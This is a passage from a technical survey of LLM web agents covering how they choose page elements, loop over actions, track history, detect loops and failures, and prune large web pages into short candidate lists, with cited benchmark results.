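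*Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents* (Röder, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) examines SeeAct's components to find where it loses accuracy. In the version studied, the software divides the candidates by section of the page, and the model proposes an action for each section. This is close to Shameem's design, except that SeeAct used the first proposal that wasn't "None". When the researchers had a model choose among the proposals instead, GPT-4o's accuracy over 490 steps rose from 48.8% to 54.3%.

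They also tried giving the model its text options before it decided what to do. GPT-4o then identified the right element within the section that contained it in 79.7% of cases, up from 70.2%, but its final accuracy fell to 51.0%. When given the list, the six models tested tended to pick something in nearly every section, including those where nothing needed doing, whereas GPT-3.5 had answered "None" too often. They produced an average of 3.9 proposals from five sections, compared with 2.5 from four sections before. The extra proposals made the final choice harder, with accuracy averaging 73.1% for two proposals and 56.0% for four.

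### Choosing between two elements

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V planned well and that grounding held it back. Shlomov, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *From Grounding to Planning*, reached the opposite conclusion with GPT-4o. They first removed the planning by telling the model which element to find, with instructions such as "Click Submit". It found the right one in 703 of 777 Mind2Web steps, or 90.4%. For those 703 steps, the researchers then gave the model only the overall goal and its past actions, and made sure that the right element was among the options. Accuracy depended heavily on the number of options:

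| Options | Element accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 86% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 70% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 30 | 62% |
| 50 | 58% |
| All | 47% |

Random guessing would get half of the two-option cases right, so 86% is a modest score. Shlomov and colleagues take this score as proof that deciding what to do next is the main obstacle, and they doubt that a smarter model would help much. They think the main thing agents lack is outside knowledge about how to do a given task.

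The scoring weakens that conclusion, because Mind2Web accepts only the action that the human worker recorded. Röder and colleagues classified Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors by hand and judged that 39% were reasonable alternatives, such as opening a brand's page instead of the "Shoes" category. Another 11% were filters applied in a different order. If the same shares held here, about half of GPT-4o's errors with two options would be defensible. The true share is probably lower, since a list of two often won't include a second sensible action, but the 14% error rate may still overstate how often GPT-4o misjudged the next step.

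The same numbers give a rough estimate of the accuracy of MindAct's tournament. For the right element to be chosen from 50 options, the model must pick it from a group of five twice and then from a final pair. If the rounds were independent, that would happen in 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.86, or about 48%, of cases, below the 58% that GPT-4o achieved with all 50 options in one list. A real tournament should do better than this estimate because the rounds aren't independent, and an element that clearly fits the goal will tend to win every time. Still, the tournament has no obvious advantage for a model that can read the whole list.

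### One long list

Most current agents put everything they keep from the page into one prompt, and the model chooses once. This way, the model doesn't have to judge an option without seeing the others.

*WEPO* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to choose this way, with 50 candidates and the elements around them in a single input. The training data paired each correct action with three wrong ones on elements close to the right element in the DOM, since neighbours tend to have similar functions. Training raised the probability of the correct action and lowered that of the wrong ones, relative to the original model. With this training, Llama-3-8B reached a step success of 63.5% on Mind2Web, compared with 55.1% for the same model in MindAct. *WEPO* changed both the format and the training, so the 8-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the single list, but the result does show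 that a fairly small model can choose without rounds of five. Picking the wrong elements at random instead of from nearby gave 61.1%, so learning to separate neighbours accounted for only a small part of the gain.

Models pick the correct option less often when the list is longer. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with five to 640 options, exactly one of them correct. The tasks included choosing a diagnosis from a hospital record and finding the passage relevant to a question, but none used web pages. GPT-5.4 picked the right diagnosis in 98.5% of cases with five options, 77.5% with 160 and 49.0% with 640. Llama-3.1-8B fell to about 2% with 640.

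Prompt length doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy as options are added. On the passage task, Llama's accuracy fell from 95.3% with five options to 62.2% with 160, but adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt left it slightly higher. The same padding lowered Llama's accuracy by 8.5 points on the diagnosis task. Lin and colleagues found that the models' scores for the right answer dropped sharply as the list grew, while their scores for the wrong answers stayed fairly level.

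An option's position in the list also affected the model's choice. When choosing from 160 diagnoses, three open models took between 46% and 81% of their answers from the first fifth of the list, although the correct answers were spread evenly. The preference remained when the researchers numbered the list backwards, so the models favoured early entries rather than low numbers. Renumbering a web page's controls would therefore not remove the effect.

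Lin and colleagues tested two remedies on Llama-3.1-8B with 160 passages. One was a tournament much like MindAct's but without "None". It raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.0% but took 42 calls per question. Larger groups generally worked better than small ones, and an option that lost an early round could not return. The other remedy showed the model the whole list several times in different orders, then had it choose among its own answers. This reached 76.5% with an average of under six calls. However, a repeat of the shuffling with five random seeds, on the same model, dataset and list length, averaged only 54.4%, so the benefit of shuffling is uncertain.

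Large models seem to have little trouble with the order of a short list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, took exam questions with four options and placed the correct answer in each position in turn. They measured the gap between a model's accuracy at its best and worst positions:

Δ = max<sub>k</sub> acc(k) − min<sub>k</sub> acc(k)

where acc(k) is the accuracy with the correct answer in position *k*. On English questions the gap averaged 20.7 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 4.4 points for GPT-5.2. It nearly vanished for DeepSeek-V3.2 when the model reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5.2 still showed a gap of 20.8 points on questions in Chinese, which is a reason not to assume that results from English pages hold elsewhere.

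It isn't clear how far these results carry over to a web page with hundreds of controls. Li and colleagues tested only four options. Lin and colleagues ran their detailed tests of position on smaller open models, so the drop in GPT-5.4's accuracy may have other causes. Many controls on a page, such as footer links, are also easier to rule out than a wrong diagnosis.

Order can still sway recent models while they are searching for information. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that changed only the order of documents on a page of search results. Putting a document supporting a wrong answer ahead of one supporting the right answer had a detectable effect on nine models, of between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten tested. The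 models were choosing what to read and believe, which is not quite the same as choosing a control, but a browser agent that opens search results has to do both.

Shuffling the options would be a risky remedy on a web page because it separates controls from the text around them. It sharply reduced success in tests by Chi and colleagues. Before shuffling, an agent would have to add the surrounding text to each option, for example by writing the fare into the line for its "Select" button.

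## Repeating the choice until a goal is reached

Choosing an element completes only one step of a task. The agent can't choose all its clicks in advance, because some of the controls it will need don't exist until an earlier action creates them. The program therefore runs in a short loop:

```
history = []
repeat at most max_steps times:
    page = observe(browser)
    options, map = build_list(page)
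    action = choose(goal, options, history)
    if action is "done": stop
    result = execute(action, map)
    wait until the page settles
    add page, action and result to history
stop and report failure
```

If the software reads the page too soon after an action, the list will lack whatever that action was about to produce. *STEWARD* (Tang and Shin, 2024) describes an agent that opens an address and waits for the network traffic to stop. Vardanyan's agent can also wait until a particular text, such as a loading message, appears or disappears.

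### A flight search in several steps

Take the search for a flight from Oslo to Lisbon on 14 March, this time with an encoder that detects click handlers and therefore lists the date picker:

```
[1] link "Sign in"
[2] textbox "From"
[3] textbox "To"
[4] clickable "Departure date"
[5] button "Search"
```

The model replies `type 2 "Oslo"`. A script on the page then adds a list of suggestions that was not in the DOM before:

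```
[1] link "Sign in"
[2] textbox "From" value "Oslo"
[3] option "Oslo Gardermoen (OSL)"
[4] option "Oslo Torp (TRF)"
[5] textbox "To"
[6] clickable "Departure date"
[7] button "Search"
```

Many travel sites accept an airport only if the user picks it from such a list, so typing the name isn't enough. The first five steps might go like this:

| Step | Change since the previous list | Reply |
|---|---|---|
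| 1 | – | `type 2 "Oslo"` |
| 2 | Two airports appear as 3 and 4 | `click 3` |
| 3 | The airports disappear, and the To field is 3 again | `type 3 "Lisbon"` |
| 4 | "Lisbon (LIS)" appears as 4 | `click 4` |
| 5 | The suggestion disappears, and the date picker is 4 again | `click 4` |

The fifth step opens a calendar. The agent still has to pick the date and press Search, so it takes seven steps before any flights appear.

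### The loop as a decision process

Enomoto and colleagues describe this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly without seeing everything that matters. It has six parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the flight search |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states | The page plus everything behind it, such as the seats left on each flight |
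| A | The possible actions | Clicks and typed text |
| O | The possible observations | The option lists the model might receive |
| P | The transition function, which gives the next state | Typing "Oslo" leads to a page with suggestions |
| Ω | The observation function, which turns a state into an observation | The encoder |
| R | The reward function | 1 if the agent ends with the right flights on screen, otherwise 0 |

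At step *t* the site is in state s<sub>t</sub> and the model receives o<sub>t</sub> = Ω(s<sub>t</sub>). (Here *o* stands for an observation, not an operation.) The model then chooses an action with probability

π(a<sub>t</sub> | I, o<sub>t</sub>, (o<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>), …, (o<sub>t−1</sub>, a<sub>t−1</sub>))

where *I* is the prompt with the task in it and the pairs are the earlier observations and actions. The action leads to the state s<sub>t+1</sub> = P(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>), and the process continues until the agent stops or reaches the step limit. Only then does the test's scoring program calculate the reward.

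Treating P as a fixed function is a simplification, because the same action on a live site can lead to different states. For example, another customer may buy the last seat between two steps.

The formula includes the history because different states can produce the same observation. An empty search form looks the same at the start of the task as it does after the agent has tried one airport, found no flights and gone back. Without a record of the earlier attempt, the model has no basis for choosing differently the second time.

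### Indexes that go out of date

In the flight search, index 4 refers sometimes to the date picker and sometimes to an airport. This is not a problem as long as the model answers from the latest list, but every new list requires another call to the model. To reduce the number of calls, some agents send several actions at once. Vardanyan tested this with GPT-5.1 on a form with 28 fields, and grouping the actions cut the time from 245 seconds to 105.

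The same shortcut could fail on the flight page. If the model sends `type 2 "Oslo"` and `type 3 "Lisbon"` together, and the software renumbers the page in between, the second command could end up referring to Gardermoen airport. Playwright would report an error, because a suggestion doesn't accept text, but a click would have succeeded. Vardanyan gives a worse example, in which number 10 is a "Cancel" button in one snapshot of the page and a "Delete" button in the next.

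To prevent this, Vardanyan puts the snapshot's number in front of the index. The reference `1:10` means element 10 in snapshot 1, and the software rejects it if snapshot 1 is no longer current. The agent then loses a turn but doesn't delete anything.

The software can also give each element an identifier that stays the same between observations. *Region4Web* (Kwon and Lee, 2026) uses either the number that Chrome assigns to the DOM node or BrowserGym's `bid`. When the suggestions open, they get new identifiers and the To field keeps its old one. The software can then compare two observations to find which elements are new, gone or changed.

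A lasting identifier is attached to the DOM node, not to what the user sees. If a script deletes the To field and builds an identical one, the new field gets a new number and the old number no longer refers to anything on the page. A script can also change a button's label from "Cancel" to "Delete" without replacing the button, which then keeps its identifier although it now does something else.

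Most steps don't change the page this much. Kwon and Lee examined 15,394 pairs of consecutive actions in Mind2Web and found that 22% moved to a new page. Among steps that stayed on a page, 52.9% neither added nor removed elements, and 74.4% changed fewer than 5% of the elements. Outdated indexes therefore cause problems at a minority of steps, though these include common ones such as opening a menu.

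### Memory and plans

MindAct gave the model its previous actions but not the previous pages. Deng and colleagues point out that this hides useful cues, such as a menu that appears after a click. Enomoto and colleagues measured what past pages add, using 330 tasks in WorkArena. They fixed the observation as an accessibility tree and changed only the number of earlier observations in the prompt. These are the results for GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting:

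| Past pages in the prompt | Task success | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 6,720 |
| Last four, in full | 58.8% | 26,184 |
| Last nine, in full | 58.8% | 39,011 |
| Last nine, as differences | 58.8% | 13,670 |

A difference contains only the characters that changed from one page to the next. For GPT-5.1, it gave the same gain as nine full pages and used about a third of the tokens.

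The gain is ten more tasks out of 330, which could be chance. The evidence is stronger across models, because nine full pages improved results in all nine model settings and differences did so in eight. Differences are cheaper but don't always keep the whole benefit. The largest gain was for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget, which went from 28.5% to 39.4% with full pages but only to 33.3% with differences.

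Showing the agent past pages seems to help mainly by keeping it from repeating its last action. Adding them tended to lower the share of actions that repeated the previous one, especially when the models reasoned only briefly. All the tasks ran on one company's software and ended after 15 steps at most, so the experiment can't show how much history an agent needs on longer tasks or other sites.

Vardanyan's agent discards old pages and keeps notes. With every action, the model writes whether the last step worked, what it needs to remember and what it will do next, an idea taken from Browser Use. If the task is to email an order number, the number goes into the notes before the agent leaves the shop's tab. After 15 actions, a full history took more than 43,000 tokens, while the notes kept the total at about 12,600. Vardanyan doesn't compare success with and without the full history. One weakness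 of notes is that the model has to recognise a detail as important when it first sees it.

Agents can also reuse notes from earlier tasks. In *JEF-Hinter*, Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues (2025) have a model read records of past runs, including failed ones, and write short hints, such as to hold Ctrl when selecting several items in a list. They designed the method largely for work that recurs in the same software, so it is less useful on a site the agent has never visited.

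A written plan can keep the agent working toward the goal. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) compared two agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One chose each action as it went along, while the other wrote a complete plan after seeing only the first page, then received that plan in its prompt at every step. Both agents attempted WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website.

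The agent without a plan completed 38.4% of the tasks and the one with a plan 36.3%. These totals are hard to trust, because the success rates reported for the individual sites are all 13% or lower. The comparison with human demonstrations is more informative, and there the agent without a plan carried out 82% of the steps a person had taken, against 58% for the planner. The planner more often did what it had just said it would do (89% against 82%). Shahnovsky and Dror describe their planner as an untuned proof of concept, so a plan that the agent revises as it sees new pages might do better.

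### Errors and repeated actions

An agent can correct a mistake only if it can detect the mistake. The easiest mistakes to catch are actions that the browser library rejects with an error, such as a click on a disabled button or on a control that another element covers. Vardanyan's agent passes the error message to the model together with a fresh snapshot. For instance, if a custom drop-down menu doesn't respond to the command for selecting an option, the model can click the menu open and then click the option. Under the prompt's rules, the model must never retry the same action, and must reconsider the goal if a second approach fails too.

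Many failed actions produce no error message. *Avenir-Web* (2026) describes an agent that treats a click as a failure if nothing on the page changes afterwards. After typing, it also reads the field's value back to check that the text is there. A check that looked only for new or missing elements would reject many actions that had worked. Kwon and Lee found that more than half of the correct steps within a page add and remove no elements, since filling in a field or ticking a box may change only a value.

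If the agent doesn't notice a failure, it may repeat the action indefinitely. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as a repeated command with identical arguments that returns the same observation as before. In the flight search, steps 4 and 5 are both `click 4`, but the page changes between them, so the second click does something new. Software that compared only the commands would wrongly flag this as a loop.

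Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *BrowserForge*, classified 100 runs by an agent with a small model of 4 billion parameters on live websites:

| How the run went | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Clicked the same spot at least four times with no effect | 29% |
| Went back at least three times | 22% |
| Ended with at least five scrolls in a row | 20% |
| Ended properly | 11% |
| Met a CAPTCHA or other block | 9% |
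| Reached the limit of 30 steps without one of these patterns | 8% |
| Took no action | 1% |

Unproductive repetition accounts for 71% of the runs. The share that failed this way is probably lower, since the same model completed 33% of the full set of tasks, and some of the runs classed as repetition must have reached their goal. The agent worked from screenshots and coordinates, so the shares may differ for agents that use an option list.

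Programs differ in how strictly they respond to loops. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026), the software first warns a phone agent and shows it the evidence of the loop. If the software detects a loop again before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the current part of the task as failed and makes the agent plan again. *CANDID* (2026) has a model confirm that the agent is stuck, then bars the agent from repeating the action. Shahnovsky and Dror ended a run when the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row.

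The last safeguard is a step limit. Enomoto and colleagues allowed 15 steps, Shahnovsky and Dror 30, and the phone agent's developers 400. A low limit saves money on hopeless runs but also ends some that would have succeeded. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 8% of runs reached the limit, and these were still making plausible progress.

### Deciding that the task is done

An agent may stop before the task is finished, or continue afterward and undo its work or place an order twice. In the simple loop above, the model that chooses the actions also decides when to stop. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) identifies this as a weakness and proposes independently auditing each change in the task's state.

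Tang and Shin's agent, Steward, uses a separate prompt after every action to check whether the page shows that the user's goal has been reached. In a trial of 30 tasks on live websites, Steward completed 40%, and it stopped correctly in 71% of those. Some of the other tasks failed because it stopped too early. The trial was small and used models from 2023 and 2024, but it shows that an agent with a separate check can still stop too early or continue after reaching the goal.

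Newer agents still stop too early. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) identifies three recurring failures in web research, one of which is giving a final answer based on partial results. Training reduced imperfect runs but also made agents more willing to give a final answer, so a larger share of the remaining errors came from these three failures. *CANDID* guards against one version of the problem by not letting an agent declare the task done while it is recovering from a loop.

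For the flight search, a useful check would look for Oslo, Lisbon and 14 March on the results page. Checking only that the agent pressed Search would be much less reliable, because the site may have rejected the form.

### How errors add up over many steps

An agent that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, independently of the others, completes the task with probability p<sup>n</sup>. The best MindAct model had a step success of 52.0% on new tasks from familiar websites. For Mind2Web's average of 7.3 actions, that gives

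0.52<sup>7.3</sup> ≈ 0.008

The formula predicts a task success rate of 0.8%, or about two of the 252 tasks. Deng and colleagues measured 5.2%, or 13 tasks. To complete 90% of tasks, an agent would need a step success rate of 0.9<sup>1/7.3</sup>, or about 98.6%.

Part of the gap between 0.8% and 5.2% comes from using an average length. At 52% per step, an agent completes a three-step task 14% of the time and a twelve-step task almost never. It would complete 7% of an equal mix of the two, but the formula gives 0.7% for their average length of 7.5 steps. Differences in difficulty have a similar effect. If every task took 7.3 steps, and an agent got 90% of steps right on half the tasks and 14% on the other half, it would still average 52% per step but would complete about 23% of the tasks.

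On a live site, unlike in Mind2Web, steps also affect one another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examines how a model's earlier errors lead to later ones. In a manual review, an estimated 33% of failures in WebShop, a simulated online shop, fit this pattern, though judging which steps were correct was partly subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed. It concludes that runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong.

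The formula also assumes that a single error is fatal. Suppose instead that the agent notices and reverses a wrong action with probability *r*, then tries the step again. The probability *q* that it eventually gets the step right satisfies

q = p + (1 − p) r q

because it either succeeds at once or makes an error, reverses it and is back where it started. Solving for *q* gives

q = p / (1 − (1 − p) r)

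With *p* at 52% and *r* at 80%, *q* is 84%, and the agent would complete 29% of 7.3-step tasks instead of 0.8%. The extra attempts use up steps, so a tight step limit would reduce the gain. For an action the agent can't reverse, such as a payment, *r* is zero.

An *r* of 80% may be too high for the older models. In Shahnovsky and Dror's tests, when the agent without a plan left the human's sequence of steps, it returned to it 36% of the time, and the planner did so 31% of the time. These rates only roughly approximate *r*, because an agent can leave the human's sequence without making a mistake. If *r* were 36%, the formula would give about 3%.

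Steward completed far more tasks on live sites than its per-step accuracy would imply. In a sample of Mind2Web tasks that averaged five actions, it matched the recorded action at about 47% of steps. Multiplying that rate over five steps gives a task success rate of about 2%, but Steward completed 40% of 30 tasks from the same sample on live sites. Some of the difference comes from valid alternative routes that Mind2Web counts as errors. Recovery from mistakes may also contribute, but the trial doesn't separate the two.

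## Reducing a large page to a short list

A developer who knows which website an agent will use can write the option list by hand. For the flight page, the list might look like this in Playwright:

```python
options = {
    "from": page.locator("#orig"),
    "to": page.locator("#dest"),
    "date": page.locator(".date-box"),
    "search": page.get_by_role("button", name="Search"),
}
```

The simple encoder also found four options on this page, but it listed the sign-in link and missed the date picker. The developer lists the date picker correctly after trying the page and seeing what the box does. Some agents go further and follow whole procedures that people wrote for particular sites. SteP, one of the agents Kwon and Lee tested, has such procedures for WebArena's websites.

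Hand-written lists stop working when a site changes. If the airline renames the class `date-box`, the third line finds nothing. In *Affordance Representation and Recognition for Autonomous Agents*, Gidey, Huber and colleagues (2025) likewise call hard-coded connections to web services brittle. Each new site also needs its own list, so on an unseen site a general procedure has to find the few useful elements in the DOM.

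### The size of real pages

Early test sets hid this problem because their pages were tiny. Deng and colleagues compared the average number of elements per page:

| Test set | Kind of page | Elements per page |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | Simplified mobile pages | 28 |
| WebShop | Simplified shop | 38 |
| RUSS | Real websites | 801 |
| Mind2Web | Real websites | 1,135 |

An agent can fit all 28 elements of a MiniWoB++ page into a prompt, but the HTML of a WorkArena page takes 40,000 to 500,000 tokens. The real pages that Schiepanski and Piël collected averaged about 140,000 tokens, and 42% of them exceeded GPT-4o's 128,000-token context window.

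A task uses very little of a large page. Kwon and Lee found that tasks in Mind2Web involve a median of six actions per page. Gidey and colleagues cite studies in which scripts, styles, trackers and other markup without meaning often made up 80 to 90% of the tokens in raw HTML. Software can therefore remove most of a page, but it has to decide what to remove before the right element is known.

### Cleaning rules

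Pruning usually starts with fixed rules. They take in the DOM or the accessibility tree and return a smaller version, without considering the task. Removing scripts and style sheets is fairly safe, since no user clicks on them. Removing repeated text is also fairly safe. An accessibility tree often contains pairs of lines like these:

```
[9] button "Search"
      StaticText "Search"
```

*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a rule that deletes the second line because the button's name already contains the same words. The rule exempts paragraphs, headings and a few similar roles, where the text line holds the prose.

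Visibility rules can remove more elements. The agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) receives only elements that are visible, uncovered, on the screen and have an identifier. It can scroll to reach an off-screen button, but it has to decide to scroll without knowing what is further down.

Deng and colleagues kept the elements that were visible and seemed to carry meaning, judging by their attributes, text and neighbours. This reduced the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. The rules kept the right element at 94.7% of steps in the training data.

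Stricter rules produce shorter lists but more losses of this kind. *Prune4Web* keeps only elements with an interactive tag or role, and attaches the text of everything else to the nearest control. On the flight page, this would remove the date picker and attach the words "Departure date" to a nearby control, perhaps the To field or the Search button.

### MindAct's ranking model

With 580 elements left, MindAct's multiple-choice stage would need 116 questions in its first round alone, so DeBERTa, the small ranking model, first cuts the list to 50.

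DeBERTa takes in two pieces of text. One is a query made of the task description and the earlier actions. The other describes a single element through its tag, its text, its most important attributes, and the text of its parent and children. For the To field, the pair might look like this:

```
query:    Find a flight from Oslo to Lisbon on 14 March.
          Earlier: type "Oslo" into "From"
element:  input, aria-label "To", placeholder "City or airport"
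```

The model reads the two together, a design called a cross-encoder, and returns a number *z* for how well they match. In training, the element that the human worker used is the positive example (*y* = 1), and random elements from the same page are the negative ones (*y* = 0). The sigmoid function turns *z* into a value between 0 and 1,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

and training adjusts the model to lower the loss

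L = −[y log σ(z) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(z))]

The training loss is small when DeBERTa gives the right element a high score and the others low ones. When the agent runs, DeBERTa scores every element on the page, and the software keeps the top 50. It then cuts the page down to those elements and their neighbours.

Most random negative examples are elements that are easy to reject, such as links in the footer. This may partly explain why DeBERTa was good at ranking the right element in the top 50 but poor at ranking it first.

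Recall at 50 was 88.9% for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% on unseen websites of a familiar kind, and 85.7% in unseen fields. Keeping 50 of 580 elements at random would give a recall of about 9%. If these figures leave out the elements that cleaning had already removed, recall on familiar sites after both steps is 0.947 × 0.889, or about 84%.

### How recall limits success

An element that the software has removed can't be chosen, however good the next model is. If R<sub>k</sub> is recall at *k*, then

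P(right choice) = R<sub>k</sub> × P(right choice | right element kept) ≤ R<sub>k</sub>

Dividing MindAct's element accuracy by its recall gives an estimate of how well the larger model chose when the right element was still available. These are the results with its largest trained model, Flan-T5-XL:

| Test | Recall at 50 | Element accuracy | Accuracy when the right element was kept |
|---|---|---|---|
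| New tasks, familiar websites | 88.9% | 55.1% | 62% |
| Unseen websites | 85.3% | 42.0% | 49% |
| Unseen fields | 85.7% | 42.1% | 49% |

On unseen sites, the ranker lost only three or four points of recall, but the model that chose among its candidates lost about 13 points. A general ranking model seems to transfer fairly well to new sites, and most of the drop in accuracy came from choosing among the candidates.

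The limit is more severe for whole tasks, which average 7.3 steps. If the ranker keeps the right element at 85.3% of steps, independently each time, a model that always picks the right element when it is listed would complete only about 31% of tasks of average length (0.853<sup>7.3</sup>). The limit is less strict on a live site, where an agent can scroll or take another route.

Keeping more elements (a larger *k*) raises recall but makes it harder for the model to choose the right one, as Shlomov and colleagues found when they tested GPT-4o with longer lists. The best *k* maximizes the product of recall and the accuracy of the model's choice, and it should be larger for models that handle long lists better.

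### A faster ranker

A cross-encoder is slow because it has to process the query again with every element. In *WebLINX* (Lù, Kasner and Reddy, 2024), a dataset in which a person instructs an agent through a chat, this kind of ranking took an average of 916 milliseconds per turn before the main model started.

Their Dense Markup Ranking is about five times as fast. It uses a dual encoder, which turns the query into a list of numbers **u** and each element into another list **v**, then compares them by the cosine of the angle between them:

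s = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| |**v**|)

The model has to process the query only once per turn, and it takes a shorter description of each element as input. But it never processes the query and the element together, and its recall is slightly lower than the cross-encoder's.

Overall results improved despite the slightly lower recall. On familiar sites, a Flan-T5 model with 3 billion parameters scored 31.1 with the new ranker and page format, compared with 25.7 for a MindAct model of the same size. On new kinds of pages, the scores were 23.8 and 20.9. The new format includes all of an element's attributes, its path through the DOM and its position on the screen. When the text is too long, the software chooses which parts to shorten instead of cutting off the end. The ranker and the format changed together, but a less accurate ranker can't explain the gain, so the better description of the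 candidates probably does.

### Scoring programs written for each step

*Prune4Web* replaces the ranking model with a short program whose settings a language model writes for each step:

1. A planning model looks at a screenshot and writes the next sub-task, such as "Type Lisbon into the destination field".
2. A filtering model reads the sub-task, but not the HTML, and returns keywords with a weight for each.
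3. An ordinary program searches the cleaned page for those keywords and scores every element.
4. The 20 highest-scoring elements go to a third model, which chooses one.

An element's score adds up all the matches between the keywords and its text or attributes:

S(e) = Σ w × α × β

Here *w* is the keyword's weight and α is the quality of the match, which is highest when the keyword equals the whole text and lowest when the two are only similar. The factor β is highest for matches in visible text, lower for attributes such as `aria-label` and `placeholder`, and lowest for `class` and `id`.

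As an invented example, suppose the keywords are "to" with weight 2 and "airport" with weight 3. Let α be 4 when a keyword matches the whole text and 2 when it matches a single word, and let β be 2 for attributes such as `aria-label`. The To field gets 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 points for its `aria-label` and 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 for the word "airport" in its placeholder, or 28 in total. The most obvious keyword, "destination", would score little or nothing, because the page uses that word only in the shortened form `dest`. The method's main weakness on an unseen site is that the filtering model has to guess the developer's vocabulary.

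The method did very well in a test on 1,101 examples from Mind2Web. In all three rows below, the model that made the final choice had 3 billion parameters and training for the job:

| What the model received | Recall at 20 | Grounding accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The full HTML | – | 46.8% |
| 20 elements chosen by the scoring program | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| 20 elements guaranteed to include the right one | 100% | 90.3% |

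The last two rows fit the formula for recall well. Multiplying 97.5% by 90.3% gives 88.0%, almost exactly the accuracy measured.

The jump from 46.8% to 88.3% applies only when the agent is given the correct sub-task. For this test, GPT-4o wrote the sub-tasks using recordings that included the right action. When Prune4Web had to generate its own sub-tasks, it picked the right element in 58.4% of steps on familiar sites and 50.2% on unseen ones. This is still better than MindAct's 55.1% and 42.0%, but the lead is much smaller.

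The trial on live websites gives little support for the filter. GPT-4o completed 42.1% of tasks with or without it, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini improved from 26.3% to 31.6% with it. *Prune4Web* describes a set of 30 tasks, but these percentages fit 19 tasks (8/19, 5/19 and 6/19). If there were 19 tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed only one more with the filter than without it.

Language models can also do the filtering directly. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes FocusAgent, in which a smaller model reads the accessibility tree and picks out the lines relevant to the task. This cut the size of observations by more than half on WorkArena and WebArena. It also made prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page, less likely to succeed. LineRetriever's designers, who built a similar tool, warn against keeping only text that resembles the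 goal, since an agent also needs what its later actions will depend on. For example, an agent looking for the cheapest flight may need a menu labelled "Sort by", which shares no words with the request.

### Downsampling the DOM

Schiepanski and Piël shorten the whole page instead of selecting elements from it. Their algorithm, D2Snap, borrows an idea from image processing, where software shrinks a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels. It takes in a DOM and returns a smaller but still valid DOM, using different methods for three kinds of content:

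- It merges containers into their parents and moves their contents up a level. It never merges elements that it recognises as controls.
- It drops attributes whose relevance score is below a threshold. GPT-4o supplied the scores in advance, without seeing the test pages.
- It ranks the sentences in each piece of text by how central they are and drops the lowest. At least one sentence always remains, so a button keeps its label.

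D2Snap could remove the outer `div` from the hotel form's Guests field and keep the label and the input box. But the flight page's date picker is also a `div`, and its tag doesn't mark it as a control. Merging could remove that `div` and its class name, `date-box`, and leave only the words "Departure date".

The version that Schiepanski and Piël recommend reduced the average page from about 140,000 tokens to 21,000, and every page then fitted into GPT-4o's window. GPT-4o named suitable elements for 73% of the 52 page states, compared with 42% (22 states) for the full DOM. Much of this gain probably comes from making the pages fit, because the full DOM was too long in 22 of the 52 states. If all of those counted as failures, GPT-4o succeeded on 22 of the 30 it could read, which is also 73%. Those 30 were shorter and perhaps easier, so shortening a page that already fits may still make a difference.

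Attributes took up the most space. Compared with a moderate setting, removing most attributes shrank the pages by 53%, merging most containers shrank them by 18%, and cutting most of the text shrank them by 2%. Success changed by no more than two pages out of 52 in each case, which is too few to rank the three by usefulness. D2Snap can't read some embedded frames or anything drawn on a canvas.

### Grouping elements into regions

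People tend to work in one part of a page at a time. Kwon and Lee found that 81.7% of pairs of consecutive actions in Mind2Web were closer together in the DOM than a typical random pair. Their method, Region4Web, therefore divides the page into regions that each serve one purpose, such as a search form or a list of results.

It starts from the accessibility tree and works upward from the smallest elements. At each link between a parent and a child, a small trained model decides whether the child belongs to the parent's region or starts a new one. A language model with 0.6 billion parameters then describes each region's purpose and current state. On the flight page, it might describe one region as a form for choosing a route and date, with the destination still empty.

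When the agent opens a page, its main model reads these descriptions and selects the regions it needs. The selected regions appear in full, with all their controls, and the others appear only as a short statement of purpose. If the agent selects the wrong region, it can bring back the rest with a command called `view_all`. Pruning mistakes are therefore easier to correct than in MindAct, where the model cannot retrieve the elements the ranker removed.

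Kwon and Lee tested the method with four models on WebArena. On average, observations became 43% shorter, from 6,437 tokens to 3,671, and task success rose by 2.3 points. A gain of that size could be due to chance for any one model, but success improved for all four. Selecting regions uses some of the tokens saved, as does `view_all`, which agents used in 38% of tasks. With GPT-5.1, the median total number of tokens per task, including both of these, fell by 25%.

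An experiment on 165 of the tasks suggests that the grouping itself helps. GPT-5.1 completed 48.5% of them with the ordinary accessibility tree, 53.9% when it selected regions, and 46.1% when it selected individual elements. Observations were about equally short with selected regions and selected elements.

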